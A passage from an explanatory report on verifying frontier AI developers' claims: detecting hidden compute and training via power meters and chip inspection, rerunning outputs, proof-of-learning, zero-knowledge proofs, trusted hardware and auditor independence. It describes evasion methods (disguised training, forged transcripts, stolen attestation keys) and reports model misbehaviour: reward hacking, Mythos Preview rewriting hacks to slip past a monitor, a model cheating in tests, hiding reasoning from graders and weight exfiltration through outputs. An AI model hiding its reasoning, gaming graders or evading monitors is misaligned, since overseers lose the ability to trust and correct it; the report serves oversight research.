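Kimpson and colleagues tried hiding work this way on a real chip. In the most successful attempt, the declared work used about 22% of the chip's capacity and the hidden work was equal to another 41%, yet the energy total matched that of an honest run. Their theoretical limit for hidden work was 116% of capacity, which is possible because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster.

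The limit falls to 5.9% if the auditor can also rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work resembles one of two realistic workloads on a chip that is already warm. But no method of checking the clock speed is ready for use, and without one the limit stays at about 100% even if the auditor reruns the work. The hidden operations that use the least power multiply zeros, which achieves nothing, so the worst case somewhat understates what the meter can detect.

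These measurements come from one chip model, and the paper includes none for a whole data centre. If the 5.9% applied to the 100,000-chip example, it would allow about 2 × 10^26 hidden operations a year, since the paper measures capacity at peak speed. That is three times the remainder the auditor was trying to explain. A power meter can therefore help detect gross under-reporting of chips, but it is a poor way to account for the remaining operations.

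### Inspecting a random sample of chips

Another way to find hidden work is to inspect the chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes this for governments that want to enforce limits on training. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally copy the weights held in the chip's memory and store a hash of the copy for inspectors. The chip's owner would have to supply a record of the training run that produced those weights. Inspectors would physically examine a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

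The arithmetic is the same as for sampling agent sessions from a log. If a hidden workload uses a fraction f of the chips, the chance that k random inspections will find it is

1 − (1 − f)^k

For a 90% chance of finding a workload, inspectors need 45 inspections if it uses 5% of the chips and about 230 if it uses 1%. The total number of chips hardly matters, so inspecting a sample is attractive for runs that use a large share of them.

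Shavit's full formula also allows for the chance that a chip took part in a run but saved no copy. With one copy every ten days on average, about 5% of chips would have none after 30 days, which raises the number of inspections needed from 45 to 48. For a company with 100,000 chips like those in the example, he estimated that enforcing a limit of about 10^25 operations would take about 770 inspections a year. Those inspections would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, but only if the run reaches at least twice the limit.

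The formula assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips, choose from it at random, and get access before the company can swap anything. It also assumes that every chip that took part holds a trace inspectors can recognise, and that tampering leaves visible damage. Shavit planned to make the list complete by tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. But he noted that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold, many without the necessary security features and some perhaps impossible to locate.

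His plan deliberately leaves out small training runs and fine-tuning. It could in principle cover internal use, because a chip that runs a model also holds its weights, and he suggested that inspectors could check those weights in much the same way. But if an undeclared model ran on eight of 100,000 chips, all in one server, inspectors would have to examine about 25,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding it.

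Later proposals rely less on visits. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could issue signed measurements of the work they do. Other researchers have run experiments to see whether they can tell what a chip is doing from its electrical behaviour.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference leave different physical traces. During inference, the chip passes data forward through the model to produce an answer. During training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass.

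Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They used data from 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. The classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The hardest disguises exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. When one of these disguises was new to the classifier, it caught 43% to 87% of the training.

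A company that controls its chips' software could report false readings, so this method needs tamper-resistant hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided the problem by clamping a current probe around a chip's power cables. Their classifier used five-second recordings to separate training, inference and non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which causes a short, deep dip in power.

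The most effective disguise in the tests was to mix small adapter updates into long stretches of inference. The classifier detected this only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to check for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The four kinds of disguise tested also reduced the operator's training speed by between 28% and 69%.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so a new way of disguising it might fool them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the detector instead learned only what permitted work looks like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on a test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

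At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and the experiment used only one chip and a very small model. The detector could also fail without warning. When training made up 5% of the recordings that Kimpson used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed all of one kind of hidden training and still raised no alarms on permitted work. A company could exploit this by secretly training a model while the auditor was recording its "permitted" work.

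Measuring a whole building's power with one meter would be much cheaper than putting a probe on every chip. During a large training run, power use rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for this pattern. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of disguised runs. In small experiments, this disguise also required about two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model. However, all the power data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar pattern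 of power use would also set off the alarm.

The bigger limitation for an audit of internal use is that frontier developers train and run models all day, and both are allowed. A classifier that distinguishes training from inference could help to check that a cluster reserved for inference does no training, but it can't distinguish a declared model from an undeclared one of similar design. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to separate from inference, because a model generates many answers between updates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules as inference and fine-tuning become more powerful.

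### Rerunning recorded outputs

To check which model produced an output, an auditor can rerun a random sample of logged prompts and answers on a trusted copy of the declared model. This tests each sampled answer against what the declared model should have produced, whereas the statistical identity tests compare two sets of answers.

A model's answer is hard to reproduce exactly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The order depends on the chip, the software and how many other users the machine is serving. *DiFR* cites a test in which a model set to always choose the most likely token received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input matched token for token in 16 of 20 comparisons.

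*DiFR* describes a way to tolerate this noise. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the company logs the seed, the auditor can reproduce them. For each position in the answer, the trusted copy gives every possible token a score, adds the random number for that token, and picks the highest total.

Suppose the trusted copy's winning token has a total of 7.31 and the logged token has 7.30. The gap of 0.01 is probably rounding noise. If the logged token had 4.20 instead, the gap would be 3.11, and it would be hard to explain how the declared model chose it. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

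With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a heavily compressed copy of a model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Results were weaker when the auditor's chips differed from the company's, and for one 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the test did not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting.

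The experiments covered compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not neighbouring checkpoints from the same training run, which might differ less from each other than a compressed model does from its original.

Rerunning takes fairly little computing power because the auditor already has the full answer. The trusted copy can process all the answer's tokens at once, which is typically three to five times faster than generating them. Rechecking 1% of a company's outputs would therefore take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing power the company used to produce all of them. The company would also have to store prompts, answers, seeds and settings, which raises the same privacy problems as other logs of internal use.

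The same check can catch a model or an intruder smuggling out secrets in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate, well-protected server that reruns outputs and flags those the model should not have produced. For the 30-billion-parameter model, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, an attacker could hide information in less than 0.5% of the data leaving the system. By that calculation, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one day. Developers therefore have their own reason to set up such a server, and an outside auditor could use its results.

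Rerunning logged queries can establish that the answers came from the declared model, but a company could keep perfect logs for that model and none for another. The auditor can use the verified logs to calculate how much computing the declared inference needed, which makes the estimate of the remaining computing more reliable. Finding out what the remaining computing was used for still requires other evidence.

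### Combining several kinds of evidence

Most of this research is about whether rival countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI, which is much harder than auditing a company. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that a country has accurately declared how it uses its chips, and checking that it has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

One proposal combines six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. One layer relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

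Only the layers that rely on people are close to ready. Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, though the amount of assurance is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined country could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Network taps and tamper-proof enclosures for servers still need design work, and to rerun sensitive workloads, the auditor would need a computing cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

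The code for *DiFR* is already public and works with vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Rahman and Tajdari have published the workloads they used to test their classifier. Electrical current probes have worked in a laboratory on single chips, while signed meters inside chips remain a proposal. *Beyond Training* (2026), which rates methods for overseeing inference, classifies tracking which data centre served a request as ready to deploy, and monitoring the power and cost of individual requests as speculative.

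A cooperative developer can already, without new hardware, share its scheduler logs, let cloud providers confirm its bills, and record seeds so that an auditor can rerun a sample of outputs. Together, these steps would make it much less likely that a large training run goes unnoticed by accident or through careless record-keeping. Even the complete six-layer system would be a poor tool for finding small-scale internal use, because Baker and colleagues designed it for activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months. A few dozen agents running an unlisted model on one server would fall far below that scale. An auditor is more likely to find them by checking access permissions or talking to the engineers who use them.

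## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of training and use

An auditor who has accounted for a company's computing power knows roughly how much training took place, but not what the training rewarded. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines published on 28 September 2026, covers what training rewards. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

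A grader is a program, often another model, that scores each attempt at a task. If the grader can read the model's reasoning, its scores may train the model to stop mentioning cheating there. This risk prompted METR's questions to Anthropic in 2025.

OpenAI worded the guideline as something developers should do, but an auditor needs a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "no grader in this run received any of the model's reasoning".

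### Inspecting the records of one run

A well-run developer should already have most of the records that could confirm this claim.

| Record | What the auditor checks | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List of training tasks and graders | Every task in the run has a named grader | Someone left a task off the list |
| Reward code | The code removes the reasoning before it builds the grader's input | The run used a different version |
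| Run configuration | Which version of the code the run used, and with which settings | Someone changed the settings midway |
| Change history | Who altered the code or settings during the run, and when | Someone made a change outside the tracking system |
| Logged grader inputs | A random sample contains no reasoning | The leak is too rare to appear in the sample |

The logged inputs are the best evidence of what the graders received, because code and settings show only what should have reached them.

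Anthropic disclosed a mistake of this kind in a risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected graphical interface tasks, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the models' reasoning.

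Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that someone who read 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught this error if they knew what to look for. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that none of 100 random samples contains any is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%.

Reading samples is a poor way to find rare errors. According to Redwood, an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of the run. An auditor would need to read at least 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding an error that rare. Redwood suggests concentrating some checks on parts of training that influence the model unusually strongly, such as the end.

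Software can also run the test by changing the reasoning in a recorded attempt, leaving everything else alone, and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the grader is reading the reasoning. This method scales to many thousands of attempts, though it could miss a grader that sees the reasoning but rarely acts on it. Redwood guesses that one person at Anthropic could have noticed the error in a few hours and built a fairly reliable check in a couple of weeks. Redwood admits this is an outsider's speculation, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost very little compared with a training run.

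### OpenAI's discovery that its graders had seen the reasoning

In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from this kind of pressure. OpenAI then built a system to detect automatically when graders could see that reasoning, scanned its past training runs, and found that they had seen it during some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

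OpenAI gave two reasons to think the error did little harm. Graders that could see the reasoning gave about the same scores as graders that couldn't. A measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The rest remains because even a small effect could matter. Two graders that can't see the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison couldn't rule out that seeing the reasoning had changed 1% of scores.

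Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or about 15 of every million attempts overall, and the grader lowered its score only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the subject, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would change. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Whether so few attempts could teach a model anything depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons.

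The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's account looks very reasonable to a reader who gives the company the benefit of the doubt, but "absolutely not convincing" to one who suspects it of reporting selectively. An auditor with the grader logs could have settled some of this by counting how often the reasoning mentioned power and checking what scores those attempts received.

Other claims about training depend on how well the company's own monitoring works. Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on realistic examples of reward hacking, and the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to rate them as severe. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detected examples, with up to 50 attempts at each and access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% then fell below the threshold for a severe issue. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, since it doesn't train its models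 against the monitor. An auditor told that a training run contained no reward hacking should ask for figures like these.

Apollo Research will be able to do some of this inspection at OpenAI, since its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also give it records of interventions in training. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which would make them hard to edit later. Neither step establishes that the reward code in the company's files is the code used to train the model. The most direct way to establish that is to repeat part of the training.

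### Repeating parts of a training run

A training transcript is a record of everything needed to repeat a run. It contains the settings, including the random seed, the training data in the order the model saw it, and a series of checkpoints. As Shavit points out, repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, and few developers would hand over all their data and weights. Auditors can instead repeat a few short segments:

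1. The developer hashes every checkpoint and every batch of data. It then hashes these hashes together in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree and the last hash is its root. The developer gives the root to the auditor or publishes it. If anyone later changes a single training example, the data will no longer match the root.
2. The auditor chooses some segments at random. The choice must come after the developer has committed to the root, because a developer who knew which segments the auditor would check could train only those honestly.
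3. The developer hands over the starting checkpoint and data for each chosen segment, and the auditor confirms that they match the root.
4. The auditor trains from the starting checkpoint on that data and compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint. Chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the auditor accepts any difference below a set tolerance.

The arithmetic is the same as for inspecting a random sample of chips. If a run has 10,000 segments and the developer faked 10% of them, the auditor needs to check 29 for a 95% chance of finding a fake, which means repeating about 0.3% of the training. If the developer faked only ten segments, the auditor would have to repeat about a quarter of the run for the same chance. Using transcripts to catch a brief deviation therefore takes far more compute than using them to catch widespread fraud.

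To cover the claim about graders, a transcript would also have to include every attempt the model made, the exact input to each grader, and the score. The auditor could rerun the graders without the reasoning, check that the scores match, and then repeat the update to the weights. Repeating the attempts would be much harder, because models choose words partly at random and agents use tools whose responses change from day to day. The transcript experiments described below used simpler kinds of training, so this part remains untested.

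### Forged transcripts

In 2020, *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* proposed hashing the training data and checking the steps between checkpoints. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues followed in 2021 with the best-known version, proof-of-learning. They designed it mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model, reasoning that a thief might have the final weights but not the training history.

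Researchers soon found ways to forge that history with less computation than honest training. Zhang and colleagues published attacks in 2022, and Fang and colleagues described more in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). In one attack, the forger starts from the finished weights and invents a path of checkpoints leading to them, placed close enough together that each step falls within the permitted error. A developer could use this to present a clean history for a model it had trained some other way.

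*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) moved from proving who owns a model to proving what data went into it, which is what auditors care about. It calls its approach proof-of-training-data. The auditor first runs tests that need little compute on every segment of the training run, such as checking whether the model's errors on particular examples changed as expected and whether the weights moved about as far as in nearby segments. The auditor then selects for retraining any segments that look odd, plus some random ones, because a developer who slipped extra data into every segment would make them all look equally normal.

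A tolerance for small differences could let a forged training record pass, so *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) tries to remove it. The developer records how its chips rounded certain numbers, and the auditor copies those choices when repeating the training. If the developer is honest, both runs produce exactly the same weights, and the auditor only has to compare two Merkle roots. The experiments reproduced the training of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on different models of Nvidia chip. This improves on approximate matching, but GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

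The most recent of these schemes, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), was tested on three even smaller models, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The tests covered three kinds of cheating: reversing the direction of some training updates, corrupting the labels on training examples, and making up the training record without doing the training. The method's combined score for catching cheats and avoiding false accusations ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 across the models, where 1 is perfect, and it rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

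SciCheck first compares statistics from the submitted run with those from a run by the verifier. This catches interference that affects every update, if the interference is strong enough. Reversing a fraction s of the signs multiplies one of the statistics by (1 − 2s)^2, so reversing a tenth of them cuts it to 64% of its normal value. Only repeating random segments caught a made-up record that copied its statistics from a genuine run. SciCheck also measures the error in each repeated segment relative to how far the weights moved, which should make the trick with closely spaced checkpoints harder.

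Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one full retraining, mostly because the verifier trained a model for comparison. At a frontier developer, every audit would require a second frontier training run. The repeated segments took much less computation, under 1.5 seconds per submission, and accounted for most of the accuracy. A large-scale version would have to rely on them and set the tolerance with less computation.

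A valid transcript also doesn't show that the training was wise. If the developer openly commits to data that teaches a model to deceive people, the auditor's retraining will still reproduce the committed weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

To repeat a segment, the auditor needs the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by letting the developer prove that it carried out a stated computation correctly without revealing the inputs. The developer first commits to its secret inputs, much as with a hash. It then turns the computation into a long list of equations and produces a short file showing that it knows values that satisfy them all. The auditor checks the file with some arithmetic, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

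In principle, such a proof could cover every step of a training run and catch a single altered update that random checks would probably miss. But these proofs are too slow to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image model. At that rate, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The paper also cites a proof that training met a mathematical standard of privacy, which could take around 100 hours for a small set of images.

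Liang and colleagues therefore prove a test result for the finished model rather than how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then runs the test and proves that the committed weights produced the result. The test could measure the model's skill at a task or how often it refuses dangerous requests.

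For a text of 512 tokens, proving the computations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. These times come from measuring the model's main operations separately, so a complete proof could take longer. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 512 tokens in about ten seconds, so with the 13-billion-parameter model, proving all its work would take at least 13 times as long as the work itself. A developer could feasibly prove a few test results, but not everything its agents do.

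A proof about the finished model can't confirm the claim about graders, because it leaves out the updates that the graders influenced. It might be more practical to prove only that a short program removed the reasoning from each grader's input, because processing text takes much less computation than training a model. Nobody seems to have tried this at scale, and the auditor would still need evidence that training used the scores the graders gave those inputs.

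With zero-knowledge proofs, the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer or the company that made its chips, but still has to trust the cryptography, the software that turns the model into equations, and whatever evidence links the committed weights to the model that staff use. Liang and colleagues use a rounded copy of the weights to keep the equations manageable, so their proof applies to that copy rather than the original weights.

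### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer in which the chip encrypts the memory and stops even the machine's owner from reading or changing the program inside. It runs ordinary software at close to normal speed, so it can handle much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can.

Hardware attestation lets an auditor check which program is running on a chip. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of the program's code. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the chip returns the hash and the number, signed with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with a hash of the code they have read. The random number stops the developer from replaying an old report.

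For the claim about graders, OpenAI could run its graders in protected areas with a program that deletes the reasoning before scoring and signs every score. An auditor would read this fairly short program once, check the attestation, and check that every score in the training record had a valid signature. This would be much stronger evidence than a sample of 100 inputs, because the auditor would notice even one unsigned score.

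The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on how much data has to leave the protected chips. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, tested models with up to 70 billion parameters. Protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7%, and there was almost no slowdown for the largest models and longest texts.

In a 2025 study of training across four Nvidia chips, however, Lee, Wang and colleagues found that protection made each training step take 8 times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. Training slowed because chips that share a training run constantly exchange results, and the protected chips had to encrypt everything they sent to each other. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips protect these connections with almost no loss of speed. If so, the main practical objection to attested training would be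 much weaker, though a frontier run uses thousands of chips rather than four.

Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker. Anyone who holds the chip maker's signing keys could forge a report, and chip makers earn much of their money from the companies under audit. A flaw in the chip's design could also make forgery possible, even if the chip maker is honest.

Physical security is a more pressing problem. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge attestations. The keys also let them make work on an unprotected Nvidia chip look protected. Intel and AMD do not claim that their products stop such attacks.

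Those promises suit the usual customer, who rents a machine from a cloud provider and worries about hackers and prying administrators. In an audit, the developer may own the building, employ the technicians and have unsupervised access to the hardware for months. Attestation is decent evidence if a separate cloud provider holds the machines, or if the auditor can seal and inspect them. It is much weaker evidence if a determined developer keeps them in its own data centre.

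| Method | False claims it would catch | False claims it would miss | What the auditor relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcript with random checks | Made-up training, or undeclared changes in many segments | A brief deviation; harmful data that the developer declared | A random choice made after the commitment |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Any step that departs from the declared method | A harmful method that the developer declared | Cryptography |
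| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | A false score, or a switch to other weights | Any false claim about how training went | Cryptography, and evidence that staff use those weights |
| Attested graders | A grader running different code | Scores from an undeclared run | The chip maker and the security of the building |

### Keeping the auditor's tests secret

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, just as developers need to protect their weights. A developer that knows the questions in a safety test can train its model to pass, deliberately or by accident, and the result then reveals little about how the model behaves elsewhere. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call protecting both sides "mutual privacy". They argue that outside evaluation can't work well without it,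 and that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly.

When evaluators test a model through an interface, they send their questions to the developer's servers. When they work on site, they may have to use the developer's laptops, as METR's and Redwood's researchers did at OpenAI. Anthropic keeps public test sets out of its training data by filtering for canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that mark a document as a test. This is sensible, but it relies on the developer's own filter and doesn't stop staff from reading the questions and adjusting the training.

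The scheme in *zkLLMPoT* keeps the auditor's questions secret only until the developer has committed to its weights. The developer must then see the questions to run the test, so the auditor needs new ones for the next model. Replacing a multiple-choice quiz is a nuisance, but a realistic test of an agent can take months to build, and using it only once would be very wasteful.

Secure hardware could hide the test questions from the developer as well as the weights from the evaluator. The two sides first read and agree on the code for a program that runs the test. The program starts in a protected area, and the chip attests to both sides that the program is the agreed one. The developer then sends its encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The program decrypts both, runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth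 and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 in this way.

But a score alone may not be enough. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the model's cheating, and an evaluator who received only a score from a sealed machine would not have known that the model cheated. Releasing full transcripts would solve this, but they could reveal the test to the developer or the model's reasoning to the evaluator. The program could release a limited number of transcripts to the evaluator alone, with the developer's consent.

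A developer might also object that it can't dispute a result from questions it has never seen. This is a fair complaint, especially if a bad score could delay a product, but a second evaluator could review the disputed questions in confidence. Tests of agents are even harder to seal off, because agents need tools, other software and sometimes the internet, and each connection could leak secrets. For now, secure hardware looks most useful for fixed sets of questions.

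### Runs and machines outside the proof

Suppose OpenAI produced a complete transcript and attested graders for one training run, and an auditor confirmed that no grader had seen the model's reasoning. The company could still have trained another model the same month with graders that did see that model's reasoning, and the evidence for the first run would be the same.

Even the first model might have the problem. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, according to Redwood Research, so a model may inherit a habit of leaving things out of its reasoning even if its own graders never saw that reasoning. The auditor would also need evidence about each of those earlier models, and the developer decides which ones to mention.

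Attestation has the same gap, because signed reports from 1,000 protected chips contain no information about the other 99,000 in a cluster. Compute accounting might expose a large undeclared run on those other chips, but it could miss an engineer fine-tuning a model there with the wrong grader, since that can take less computing time than the auditor's margin of error.

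## Who chooses, pays and restricts the auditor

Developers usually choose the outsiders who examine them, and sometimes pay them too. Even with excellent evidence, an assessor may hesitate to report bad news to a company that could replace the assessor. Economists have tested this problem in a controlled experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, but nobody seems to have run one with AI evaluators.

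### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its air and water. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant (the most common kind) cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

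Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
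3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not where or when.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers had readings repeated at a sample of these plants as well. The auditors had reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had also reported that 73% of the plants were just under the limit, but in the repeat readings only 19% were.

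Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly where the plant had neither chosen nor paid them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties for small violations, but it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit.

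The first three changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had no randomly chosen group without it. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

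### What carries over to AI

The experiment is good evidence that certificates and rotation rules can fail if the client still picks and pays the auditor. It also shows that the same auditors can do much better work when their incentives change. Duflo and colleagues believe this conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, though they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

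A pollution reading is much easier to check than most findings about AI, because a second team can sample the same chimney ten days later. If an evaluator judges that a developer's argument about sabotage is sound, a second evaluator might honestly disagree, and nobody could say which was right. Repeat checks would work better for countable facts, such as whether sampled agent sessions reached the monitor. If an evaluator misreported 10 of 100 sessions, a second team that rechecked 20 of the 100 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error.

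Random assignment is also harder with so few assessors. Between 34 and 42 firms a year audited plants in the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledged in 2025 that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits. A developer could stay on friendly terms with all of them. Evaluators also need months to learn how a developer works, so reassigning them at random each year would waste much of their time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

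The biggest difference is access. An auditor in Gujarat could collect the samples during a day's visit, but an AI evaluator sees only the logs, models and employees that the developer makes available. Even an honest evaluator can therefore publish a misleading report, and changing who pays the evaluator wouldn't prevent that.

Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity, whereas an AI evaluator's report often has no automatic consequence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions. The results in Gujarat support this warning, since the plants facing the worst penalties cleaned up and the rest mostly didn't.

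### Non-profits, paid firms and public bodies

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Working unpaid removes the most obvious financial pressure on METR, but it still needs developers to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

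An evaluator can feel pressure from a developer without taking its money. METR and Redwood Research told readers of their Hugging Face investigation that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR had shown similar restraint in its pilot with four developers. Both organisations stand by their Hugging Face findings, and they deserve credit for disclosing the concern.

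Non-profits that refuse developers' money need other donors, who may have interests of their own. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that billionaires, their foundations and a revolving door of staff tie many evaluators to the AI industry. A donor who owns shares in a developer could lose money if an evaluator publishes a damning report. An evaluator that knows about the shares may be influenced by them even if the donor never interferes.

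OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment depends on the results. That rule is important, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company.

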